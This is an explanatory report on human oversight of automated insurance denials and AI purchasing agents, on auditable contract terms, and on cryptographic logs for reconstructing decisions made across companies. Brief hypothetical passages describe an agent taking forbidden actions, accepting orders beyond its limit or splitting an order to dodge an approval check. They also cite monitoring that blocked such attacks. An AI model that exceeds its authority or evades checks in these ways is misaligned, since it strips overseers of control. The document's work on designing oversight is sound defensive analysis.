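In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that compared each bill with a list of diagnoses Cigna would pay for. The system marked the mismatches, and company doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system uses simple matching rather than AI, speeds up payment for routine tests, and does not deny anyone care because the patient has already been treated. Patients can still be left with the bill. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over the system proceed.

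UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the estimate. An employee with that target may have the formal power to override the software but a strong reason not to do so.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it had used the software to override doctors and end care too early. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care, and that its physicians make coverage decisions under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were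 true.

The families' complaint states that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 per cent. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of how often the other denials were wrong.

The reversal rate on appeal does not show how many denials were wrong overall. According to the health research organisation KFF, private Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of these denials, and the plans at least partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the appealed ones, or about 9.6 per cent of all denials. The error rate was at most 9.6 per cent if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, but over 80 per cent if those denials were wrong as often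 as the appealed ones. Some reversals followed new documents, so the original reviewer may have been right on the evidence available at the time.

A random sample gives a better estimate. The inspector general of the US health department had physicians examine 250 prior authorisation denials made by large Medicare Advantage plans in one week of June 2019. Its 2022 report estimated that 13 per cent of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved, far below 90 per cent. The sample covers all denials, whether or not software was involved, so it cannot show how much automation contributed.

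Several states have responded by requiring a clinician to make the decision. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Texas has prohibited automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025. Arizona's law, in effect since July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement. These laws generally do not apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, and federal rules govern Medicare Advantage.

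Insurers say that clinicians already make these decisions. In June 2025, their trade association, AHIP, announced a pledge that medical professionals would continue to review every request not approved on clinical grounds. But the Cigna doctors were also medical professionals, and requiring a clinician to decide will change little if the clinician has only a second to do it. Arizona's requirement for individual review would be harder to meet with decisions made that quickly.

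Medicare is now testing a similar arrangement in its WISeR pilot, which began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, such as certain nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, and receive a share of the spending they prevent. The federal Medicare agency says that licensed clinicians will make every decision to refuse a request, and that it will adjust the companies' payments for quality. But because the companies earn more when spending falls, someone else should also judge whether their reviewers are too strict.

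### How many cases people can review

Suppose a company receives 2,000 cases a day and each needs three minutes of review. That is 100 hours of work a day. If a reviewer can concentrate on cases for five hours a day, the company needs 20 reviewers, plus others to cover absences and busy days. If it employs only four, they have 36 seconds per case.

Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months, at 1.2 seconds each, amount to 100 hours of review. Three minutes each would have required 15,000 hours. A company can make this calculation before it promises that a person will review every decision.

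The company could instead use the thresholds and triggers in the previous section to send reviewers only the most doubtful tenth of its cases. Reviewing them would take ten hours a day, but nobody would check the other 1,800 cases, some of which would contain mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

Reviewers also refuse good cases, and when errors are rare, these refusals can outnumber the errors caught. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 cases are wrong, and reviewers perform as they did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. With the plain prompt, they would catch 18 errors and refuse 163 good cases. With the best display, they would catch 30 errors and refuse 278 good cases, about nine for every error caught. Reviewers who knew that errors were rare would probably refuse fewer good cases but also miss more bad ones. It would help if they could hold a case and ask a question instead of having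 to approve or refuse it.

When decisions pass between companies, the reviewer's employer may not control the reviewer's workload. A supplier's agent can send a hundred revised offers in the time a manager needs to read one. Reid and colleagues warn that in systems with many agents, oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. The contract could limit how many requests each side may send per hour, which would also stop a supplier from hiding a bad offer among dozens of harmless ones.

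### What can improve a review

A load limit caps the number of cases one person may review in an hour. The company must also decide what happens when the queue is full, because the limit is useless if the remaining cases are approved automatically. A minimum time per case is a weaker rule, since a reviewer can leave the page open without reading it. The programmers who found defects took longer, but they may have spent some of the extra time fixing them.

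A company could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some itself. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals the test. A company could plant an order that exceeds the agent's authority or a delivery date that contradicts the contract. Because it would already know the right answers, it could calculate the reviewers' catch rate, which is part of the escalation formula in the previous section.

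The company needs to plant enough errors to estimate the reviewers' catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 6 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be from 31 to 83 per cent. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50 and 69 per cent. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because reviewers may catch an absurd price every time and still miss an outdated spending limit. Some test cases should be correct, to show how often reviewers reject good orders.

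The reviewer's software must remove a planted order before any commitment is made, so that the order never reaches the other company. Likewise, an insurer should never let a planted denial reach a patient. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. Planted errors also make mistakes more common in the queue, which may help reviewers stay alert.

Reviewers need the power to stop or reverse an action, and must be able to use it without being penalised. In a chain, that power may depend on a right to withdraw from the deal, as the third section explained. A company can look for informal pressure by checking whether reviewers who often disagree with the system receive worse appraisals. If reviewers never disagree, the company should find out whether the system is excellent or the reviewers have given up challenging it.

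Practice cases with feedback are promising but not well tested for this kind of work. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28 per cent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing the results of their work. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so familiarity with the task may explain some of the improvement. The feedback did not noticeably improve how well the programmers' confidence matched their results.

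AI can help by gathering the evidence a reviewer needs. Hossain and colleagues built monitoring software that tracks where each file came from, and in their tests it detected 89 per cent of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of attacks in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 43 to 5 per cent. None of the displays they gave human participants did as well, although the two tests are not directly comparable. Software could therefore block clear violations and leave the ambiguous ones to people.

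A more convenient display can speed up review without making it more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display of an agent that works in a web browser. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In the team's earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A second model that recommends approval could make reviewers even more likely to accept wrong answers, especially if it makes the same errors as the first. It seems safer for the second model to show the relevant facts and let the reviewer decide before seeing any recommendation.

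### Does human review mainly shift the blame?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, argued in 2022 that requirements for human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies can make a flawed system look acceptable and shift responsibility from the agencies and vendors that chose it to the employees who operate it. Green proposed that before deploying an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

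The more recent experiments support the factual part of his argument. People miss many errors, often with great confidence, and the insurance cases suggest how employers can leave reviewers with little time or freedom to disagree. The risk of misplaced blame is greater when several companies are involved. If the compliance service in the server purchase wrongly passes a barred supplier, its provider can point out that the buyer's manager approved the order, even though the manager, the only person named on the approval, had no way to check the service's answer.

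An imperfect review can still be worthwhile when errors are expensive, as the previous section's thresholds showed. The design of the review also matters. In the recent experiments, volunteers who saw the original instruction and the file's history approved far fewer forbidden requests than those who saw only the next action. Supporters of well-designed review can reasonably say that many of its failures happen because reviewers aren't given enough information, time or authority. But they lack evidence that good performance lasts, because most of the experiments observed people for a single session rather than months of routine work.

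Green's condition makes sense for private companies too. They should not count a human review as a safeguard until they have measured how many errors it catches. The company that designed the review should remain responsible for the errors that get through, unless the reviewer had the means to do the job but was careless. If managers miss half of the unauthorised orders in a test with planted errors, the company should lower the agent's spending limit or have software block such orders, because telling the managers to be more careful is unlikely to be enough.

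## What must a contract say before compliance with it can be audited?

An auditor can check compliance with a contract only if records could show whether its terms were met. For example, an auditor could check the term "A named manager must approve orders above $10,000 before the agent accepts," but not "appropriate human oversight." Precise terms matter more when AI agents make the deals, because an agreement between two agents can bind both companies even if nobody has read it. If the agents make a mistake, the outcome may depend on what the companies wrote down beforehand.

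### When two machines agree

In the United States, the main rule comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Section 14, which appears in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. So the buyer in the server purchase could not get out of the order merely because no manager had seen it.

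Section 14 leaves the content of the contract to ordinary contract law. If the two agents understood "delivery within 14 days" differently, the section does not determine which of them was right. Section 10 of the same Act deals with errors in transmission. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too.

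In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law between countries, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It has legal force only where a state enacts it. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a Commonwealth model law is meant to make enactment easier. Under Article 5 of the UNCITRAL law, nobody can challenge a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, the procedure the parties have agreed determines who is responsible for a system's action. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. An unexpected result does not change the attribution.

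Article 8 softens the rule for unexpected actions, but it is optional, so a state can adopt the rest of the Model Law without it. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. The article covers systems that worked as designed as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders, according to UNCITRAL's official guide (2025). The parties can agree on a different rule.

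Article 8 would probably not help the buyer of the servers. The buyer had set the $20,000 limit that its agent used, so a $16,000 order was not surprising. The supplier also had no way of knowing that a manager had since lowered the limit. The buyer would have a better case if its agent had agreed to pay $160,000 for the same servers, since a supplier should notice a price ten times too high.

### *Quoine v B2C2*

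A similar mistake reached the Singapore Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), after a cryptocurrency exchange reversed trades made by automated systems. Quoine ran the exchange and also placed about 98 per cent of the orders that kept its market supplied with offers. B2C2 traded there using software that a director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone.

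On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped creating orders to trade the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin. A warning should have appeared, but somebody had disabled it. Over the next six days, the list of available offers gradually emptied.

Two other customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. With few offers left, Quoine's system wrongly calculated that they might be unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. B2C2's software also had too few prices to work with. Boonen had prepared for this by programming a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether (the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin), which kept the software running and protected B2C2 in extreme conditions.

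The systems made 13 trades at about 250 times the market price. B2C2 received roughly 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had no check to stop Pulsar from spending far more. Quoine's staff discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's agreement with its users stated that a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website, which warned that the company might cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value". All five judges agreed that this warning was not part of the contract. They also refused to imply a general right to reverse abnormal trades.

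Quoine's other main argument was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract can be void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. If the other party merely should have known, a court can set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably. No one at either company knew about the trades when the systems made them, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

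The majority of four looked at the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. They reasoned that both sides had used deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, so what B2C2 knew depended on what Boonen knew when he wrote the program and anything he learned before the trades. The test was whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he did not, and the majority accepted this.

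The majority also held that Pulsar and Tomita had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the trades. Quoine had therefore broken its contract, although the judges overturned a separate finding that it had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2. The majority observed that the traders had chosen not to bargain for a right to review or cancel the contracts their software made.

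Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented on the question of mistake. He thought a court could intervene when a party tried to keep the benefit of a fundamental mistake after discovering it, even if nobody had known about the mistake at the time of the trade. He would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

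The majority's approach gives companies more certainty, since a trade does not become invalid because its price later looks absurd. Lord Mance's approach better reflects how people would have behaved if they had been present. It also avoids rewarding a company for never having thought about when its software would profit.

The programmer test is hard to apply to AI agents that use language models. These systems are usually not deterministic, and the "programmer" might be the firm that trained the model, the firm that built the harness or the employee who wrote the instructions. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* treats such non-deterministic systems as a separate problem for Singapore's law of mistake. UNCITRAL's delegates considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when a system acts, but left the matter to judges.

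Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing a cancellation rule into the contract. Quoine's warning would have been hard to audit even if it had been part of the agreement, because it did not define an aberrant value. A clause letting either side cancel within a day if the price was more than 25 per cent from a named index would have settled the case with one calculation.

### Agreements required by the EU AI Act

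Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms.

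Suppose a bank buys a credit-assessment agent from a software company, which built it on another firm's language model. Nannini and colleagues explain that the law regulates the model and the agent separately, so the two firms have different duties. The software company cannot document how the whole system performs unless the model's developer tells it enough about the model. Article 25 requires the two firms to agree in writing on what the developer will provide.

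A company also becomes the provider of a system it did not build if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that that system becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that adapts a general office agent to rank job candidates takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

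The agreements that Article 25 requires are between a supplier of technology and the firm that builds with it. The article does not require an agreement between two companies whose agents trade with each other, and the server purchase is not high-risk anyway. Nor does it require the agreements it covers to give an independent auditor access. Companies that want an independent audit have to arrange it themselves.

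### Why "appropriate human oversight" is not enough

Suppose a buyer promises its supplier "appropriate human oversight" of its purchasing agent. A manager at the buyer reads a sample of orders every Friday, but the supplier assumes that someone approves each large order before the buyer sends it. After a costly mistake, the companies hire an auditor, who finds complete records of the Friday reviews but no approvals.

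The auditor can describe what happened but must decide what "appropriate" means before concluding whether the buyer kept its promise. Another auditor with the same records could reach the opposite conclusion. The companies would have paid for the auditor's opinion about good management, and any company that disliked it could reasonably reject it.

Two companies can test each term of their contract by asking what record would prove that somebody had broken it. If neither company can describe one, the term needs to state who must do what, by when, and what evidence they must keep. A general promise can stay in the contract, because a court may find it useful in a case that nobody foresaw, but it can't be the standard for an audit.

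### Terms an auditor can check

The table shows how two companies might rewrite vague terms. The figures are examples, and the right ones depend on the trade.

| Subject | Hard to audit | Possible to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | "Authorised orders" | "Authorise" means that a person listed in Annex A has approved the final terms |
| Permitted actions and limits | The agent acts within its role | The agent may buy goods listed in Annex B, up to $20,000 per order and $100,000 per month |
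| Escalation | Managers review significant orders | Orders above $10,000 wait for approval, and lapse after four working hours without an answer |
| Model changes | Reasonable notice of material changes | Ten days' notice before any change to the model, its version or its standing instructions |
| Error rate | High accuracy | No more than 2% of negotiated orders per quarter differ from the approved terms, based on a random sample |
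| Records | Adequate records | Both firms keep all messages, approvals and spending limits for seven years |
| Audit access | Reasonable cooperation | The auditor receives records within ten working days and may run two tests a year |
| Incidents | Prompt notice | Notice within 24 hours of discovering an order outside the limits |
| Disputes and cancellation | The firms resolve errors amicably | Either firm may cancel within one day if an order exceeded a limit in Annex B, and a named arbitrator decides disputes |

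Several of these terms, including agreed meanings for key words, a withdrawal period and a named arbitrator, build on proposals by Reid and colleagues described in earlier sections. Their analysis leaves out cases in which the people in charge of a company break the agreed rules. An auditor cannot leave those cases out, because one reason to hire an auditor is that a counterparty might not keep its word.

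A promised error rate means little without a method for measuring it. If an agent places 1,000 orders in a quarter and gets 15 wrong, its overall error rate is 1.5 per cent, which meets a 2 per cent limit. But if 900 of those orders are automatic repeats and all 15 errors are among the 100 that the agent negotiated, its error rate for negotiated orders is 15 per cent. The contract should say which orders the rate covers, what counts as an error and who decides whether an order is wrong.

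Notice of model changes matters because a new model may behave differently under the same instructions. In the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, two models from the same family had very different thresholds for asking a person. A buyer can only pass on notice that it receives, so it also needs its agent's vendor to promise notice. If the vendor refuses, the buyer could run a fixed set of test orders every week and report any change in the results.

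In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer contract terms written for automated deals and based on the UNCITRAL Model Law. They wrote the terms for a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute (ELI), which had not approved the draft of May 2026. Companies can put the terms in a framework agreement that governs their later deals, and an online marketplace can put them in its conditions for users.

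In this draft, the companies first decide which automated systems are "eligible". They can list particular systems, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. A list is the easiest to audit, but somebody has to update it whenever a company changes its system. If a company uses a system that isn't eligible, the contract can treat the deal as outside its terms, treat the use as a breach, or make the company accept the deal and compensate the other side for any loss.

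Each company also warrants that its system's settings match the limits in the contract. This term suits an audit because the auditor can compare the settings with the contract. Checking only the buyer's database would have missed the outdated limit in the server purchase, because the database had the correct figure. The auditor would also need to check which figure the agent used.

The draft gives three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", from which a company may be able to withdraw. They could lead to different results for the $16,000 order:

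- **The action falls outside the limits in the contract.** The buyer could withdraw only if the contract itself contained the $10,000 limit.
- **The parties could not reasonably have expected the action.** The buyer would probably have to accept the deal, since the order was ordinary for a company buying servers.
- **The action deviates from the limits that the user set in accordance with the contract.** The buyer could probably withdraw, because its manager had already corrected the limit in the database.

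The third definition favours the buyer but exposes the supplier to a limit it cannot see. A buyer that regretted a purchase could lower the limit afterwards and claim it had done so before the purchase. An auditor could detect this only with a reliable record of when the limit changed. The first definition is the easiest to audit because both companies have the same document, but a buyer may not want to reveal its real maximum price.

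Some versions of the draft's terms require a company to give "prompt" notice when it wants to withdraw from an unexpected outcome. Under one version, a company that gives notice too late has to accept the deal. The companies should replace "prompt" with a number of hours, especially if the supplier may ship the goods the same day. The draft mainly allocates risk and contains no terms on error rates, record retention or access for auditors.

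### Turning a term into a machine check

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes a way for software to check what agents do. The software keeps an ordered record, called a trace, of each message, tool call, memory access and handoff in a task. In the paper, a "contract" is a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false, either for a single step or for a whole trace. A company can derive these conditions from a legal agreement, but they are not legal agreements themselves.

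Software can enforce a condition on a single step before the action takes effect. It allows the proposed step, blocks it or rewrites it, for instance by turning an acceptance into a request for approval. A condition on the whole trace can take earlier events into account, such as whether somebody checked the supplier before the agent paid it. If a condition fails, the software identifies the first step that broke it.

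Take the term "orders above $10,000 need approval by an authorised person". A step condition might require every commitment above $10,000 to include an approval number. The supplier could check this when the order arrives. But the number might belong to another order, or to an employee who had no right to approve anything, so the companies also need a condition on the whole record:

For every commitment *c* with a value above $10,000, there is an approval *a* such that

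1. *a* came before *c*, by no more than 24 hours;
2. *a* and *c* have the same supplier, goods, quantity, price and delivery terms;
3. the approver was on the list of authorised people at the time, with a personal limit at least as high as the value of *c*;
4. the approver used a credential that no AI agent has access to;
5. nobody withdrew *a* before *c*.

The $16,000 server order fails because no one approved it. The software would have found this when the order was being committed and could have held it. If a manager had approved the servers at $15,000 and the agents had then added a $1,000 installation service, the order would fail the second condition.

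To write the conditions, the companies have to settle questions that the sentence left open, such as whether the $10,000 includes tax, which exchange rate applies to a foreign order and which message counts as the commitment. Lawyers and engineers should do this together, because an engineer who settles the questions alone is in effect writing part of the contract.

The contract needs another condition to detect the fault that caused the problem. This condition could require the agent to read its spending limit no more than one minute before each commitment and to keep the order within that limit. The purchasing agent read its limit days earlier, so its order would fail this condition at any price, even at $9,000, which would pass the approval check.

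Neither condition would catch an agent that split the purchase into two orders of $8,000. To catch this, the companies would need to add up all orders to the same supplier over, say, seven days. This calculation uses the traces of several tasks and may need records from both companies. The next section covers how they can secure and combine those records.

Conditions about time need a deadline. An auditor can never show that a supplier broke a promise to answer a complaint "in due course", because the answer might still come after the record ends. If the limit is two working days, software can report a breach as soon as two working days pass without an answer.

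Paduraru and colleagues also suggest measuring how often an agent exceeds its role by dividing its unauthorised actions by all its actions. An agent with 3 unauthorised actions out of 1,000 would score 0.3 per cent. The score is useful for noticing a change in behaviour but unsuitable as the only limit in a contract, since one of the three actions could be a $2 million order.

The framework is a proposal, and the researchers had not yet reported test results. They designed it for systems whose agents share a task and usually a coordinator, not for companies that keep their records from each other. Well-established methods exist for checking a written condition against a complete record, but it is less certain that companies will produce complete records or write conditions that capture what they mean.

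### What remains a matter of judgement

A machine check can confirm that an authorised person approved an order, but it cannot show whether that person understood the order. In the experiments described in the previous section, people often approved requests they should have refused. A contract can add a measurable requirement, such as that reviewers catch a minimum share of the errors planted in tests, but somebody still has to judge whether those errors were realistic.

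Good faith is even harder to audit. Suppose a contract requires orders placed within seven days to be added together, and a buyer's agent places a $9,900 order every eight days. Each order meets the contract's conditions. The records show the pattern, but not whether the buyer is avoiding review or simply needs that quantity of goods every eight days.

The contract can still make such a judgement easier. It could require an explanation whenever a company places more than three orders in a month within 5 per cent of the approval limit, and name the person who decides whether the explanation is good enough. An auditor can then check that the company gave the explanation on time and that the named person considered it, without having to say whether the buyer acted in good faith.

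The companies also need to decide whether the written contract or the machine check takes priority when the two disagree. The UNCITRAL Model Law recognises contracts written in computer code, but its guide notes that code often only carries out a contract whose terms are elsewhere. Suppose the contract requires approval for orders above $10,000, but a programmer sets the check at $100,000. If the wording takes priority, a $50,000 order without approval is a breach even though the software passed it. Giving the wording priority is usually better, because the managers who agreed to the contract could read it and probably never saw the code.

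## What records let an outsider reconstruct a decision made across companies?

An outsider can reconstruct a decision made across companies only if each company's records refer to the same offers, checks and approvals in a form that others can verify. Even with a complete log from every firm, the auditor still has to show that the offer one firm accepted is the offer another firm checked, and that the agent was authorized to accept it at the time. Digital signatures and related methods make these links between records hard to forge, but they cannot show that a record is true or that nothing is missing.

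### Complete logs that cannot be joined

Suppose all three firms in the server purchase kept complete logs. The buyer's log shows that its agent accepted order 8841 for $16,000 on Thursday at 14:02. The supplier's log shows that a customer accepted quotation Q-310 at 14:05. The compliance service's log shows that request 77192 passed on Tuesday.

An auditor with all three logs can guess that these entries describe one deal but can't prove it. The reference numbers differ, the clocks are three minutes apart, and the supplier may have sent the buyer several quotations that week. The auditor could phone the people involved in a single purchase, but with 5,000 orders a month, many of them for similar goods at similar prices, matching entries by time and amount would pair some that belong to different deals.

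A shared deal number in every message would help the auditor find the right entries, but it would not show which version of the offer each entry refers to. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) point out in *From Conversations to Commitments* that a completed compliance check does not establish which version the service examined. A valid permission also does not establish that a later acceptance falls within it, so each task can succeed while the deal as a whole has no proper basis.

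### What an auditor needs to link

The auditor needs answers to six questions, and the evidence is usually spread across the firms.

| Question | Record that answers it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted, and in what version? | The agent's identifier, model, tools and standing instructions | The firm that runs the agent |
| For whom did it act? | A credential that ties the agent to a company | That firm, and any counterparty that received it |
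| Under what authority? | The limit in force at the commitment, and when it last changed | The principal |
| Which offer did it accept? | The exact final terms | Both parties |
| After which checks? | Each result, with the version of the offer it covers | The checking service and its customer |
| Who approved it? | The person's name, the time and the terms they saw | The approver's employer |

The firm that runs an AI agent often did not build it, so records need to identify more than the operator. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card that separately lists the developer, the software package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. An auditor investigating a sudden rise in a purchasing agent's errors would want to know that the vendor had updated the package, even though the operator had not changed.

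*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events the log includes. For example, if the buyer's system records approvals without the approver's name, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether an authorised manager approved each order above $10,000.

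An outsider also needs records of failed attempts. Suppose the buyer's software blocks an order for $16,000, and the agent then places two orders for $8,000. A log that contains only successful actions would show two ordinary purchases. Nian and colleagues also note that a gap in a log is ambiguous. If a log has no approval entry, either nobody approved the order or the system failed to record the approval. Entries that mark the start and end of each stage would help an auditor tell these cases apart.

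### Signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and finding two documents with the same hash is practically impossible, so a hash can identify an exact version of an offer.

The supplier digitally signs its offer with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly this text. If the supplier later changes the price, the signature no longer matches the offer.

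A hash chain protects the order and content of a log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(entry<sub>*i*</sub>, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>).

If each entry in a log stores the hash of the entry before it, changing entry 40 in a log of 100 leaves a mismatch with the hash stored in entry 41. But a company that holds its own signing key can rewrite entries 40 to 100 and sign them again. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own log. Its test also failed to detect entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should have been.

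A Merkle tree makes it easier for an outsider to check a company's log. The company's software hashes each log entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. The company then signs a checkpoint, which consists of the root, the number of entries and the time. To prove that an entry is in a log of eight, the company needs to show only the entry and three hashes. For a log of about a million entries, it needs 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that the company has added entries since an earlier checkpoint without altering the old ones. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already uses these methods on a large scale.

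Checkpoints could show whether a buyer had backdated a change to its agent's spending limit. Suppose the buyer sends a checkpoint to a neutral party every hour. If the buyer claims that it lowered the limit on Monday, it must show that the change is in a checkpoint from Monday. The neutral party sees only the root, not the limit. The checkpoint proves when the entry existed, but it doesn't prove which limit the agent used.

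### When the check covered an earlier offer

The server purchase can show how these tools work together. Suppose the supplier changes its offer after the compliance check.

| Day | Event | Hash of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The supplier offers four servers for $15,000 | 3f7a |
| Tuesday | The compliance service returns a pass | 3f7a |
| Wednesday | The supplier substitutes different network cards and raises the price to $16,000 | 9c21 |
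| Thursday | The purchasing agent accepts | 9c21 |

The hashes (shortened here) show that the service checked 3f7a but the buyer accepted 9c21. If the records contained only a deal number, the pass would appear to apply to the accepted offer. Unless there is a second check, the auditor can conclude that nobody checked that offer. The deal may still have been legal, because the new cards might also have passed.

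Requiring a new check after every change would be simple to audit but wasteful, since even correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash. The service could instead sign a hash of only the fields it examined, such as the supplier, the goods and their country of origin. The pass would then remain valid if the price changed, but not if different network cards were substituted. The contract would have to list the fields covered by the hash.

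*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) presents prototype software that checks the evidence for messages between organisations. In its example, an insurance claim relies on an earlier medical result. An early version of the software contained a similar mistake. It checked that the result was genuine and belonged to the right patient case and examination, but not that it was the result the claim had relied on.

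The researchers therefore required each claim to include a signed reference to one exact result, with that result's hash and log position. In 200 trials with a genuine but wrong result, the earlier version accepted every claim and the corrected version rejected every one. The trials reused ten invented cases, so they demonstrate the flaw and the fix but not how often such errors would occur in practice.

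### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed a statement, but the statement may still be false. For example, a compliance service could sign a pass without checking anything, and its log would show nothing wrong. Eberhardt and Habiba say their design can't stop a company from signing false statements with its own key.

A signed log may also be incomplete. Messages between companies leave two copies, so an auditor can look for messages that appear in only one firm's log. Internal events usually leave one copy at most. If the purchasing agent considered a supplier and rejected it without making contact, no other firm has a record, and the buyer could leave the event out without causing any hash check to fail. The auditor would need other evidence, such as the model provider's bill, which might show more activity than the log does.

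A log entry for a sent message doesn't prove that the other company received it. Suppose the buyer's log contains a cancellation sent within the one-day limit, but the supplier denies receiving it. Alshammari and Bahsi treat only a receipt signed by the receiver as evidence that a message arrived. Even a signed receipt shows only that the supplier's system accepted the message for processing, not that anyone read it or stopped the shipment.

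A signature also doesn't show that the signer had authority to bind the company. The key identifies an account, so the auditor also needs a signed delegation that states what the agent may buy, from whom, up to what amount and until when. Eberhardt and Habiba propose a gateway at each company that checks the agent's current authority when it makes a commitment, reserves the money and stores a receipt of the check. In the server purchase, this gateway would have found the corrected $10,000 limit and refused the order. If it had approved the order, the receipt would have given the auditor evidence of the limit it used.

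An auditor checking the signatures on a three-year-old deal has to know which keys were valid then, because a company may replace its keys every year and keys can be stolen. The date in a signed message comes from the signer's own clock, so it isn't independent evidence. Alshammari and Bahsi therefore recommend keeping old public keys with their dates of use, any cancellations, and the version of the rules that applied.

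The rules matter because the software can run with some checks turned off. In one test, each of ten messages carried evidence of authority that belonged to a different message. With the authority check off, the software accepted all ten, as designed. The word "accepted" in an audit report therefore means little unless the report also lists which checks were on.

### An airline and three hotels

Eberhardt and Habiba, who both work at IBM, studied whether companies would benefit from a shared record of their agents' conversations. They began with six requirements:

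1. Recipients can verify who wrote a record.
2. Every request, proposal and decision has an identifiable author.
3. All participants can use the same published formats.
4. An acceptance refers to one exact version of an offer.
5. New participants can find each other and retrieve earlier records.
6. Only authorised parties can read sensitive records, and rules limit what an agent may disclose.

The Talea design builds on the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. The protocol provides mechanisms for the first five requirements but not the sixth, because its designers built it for public posts.

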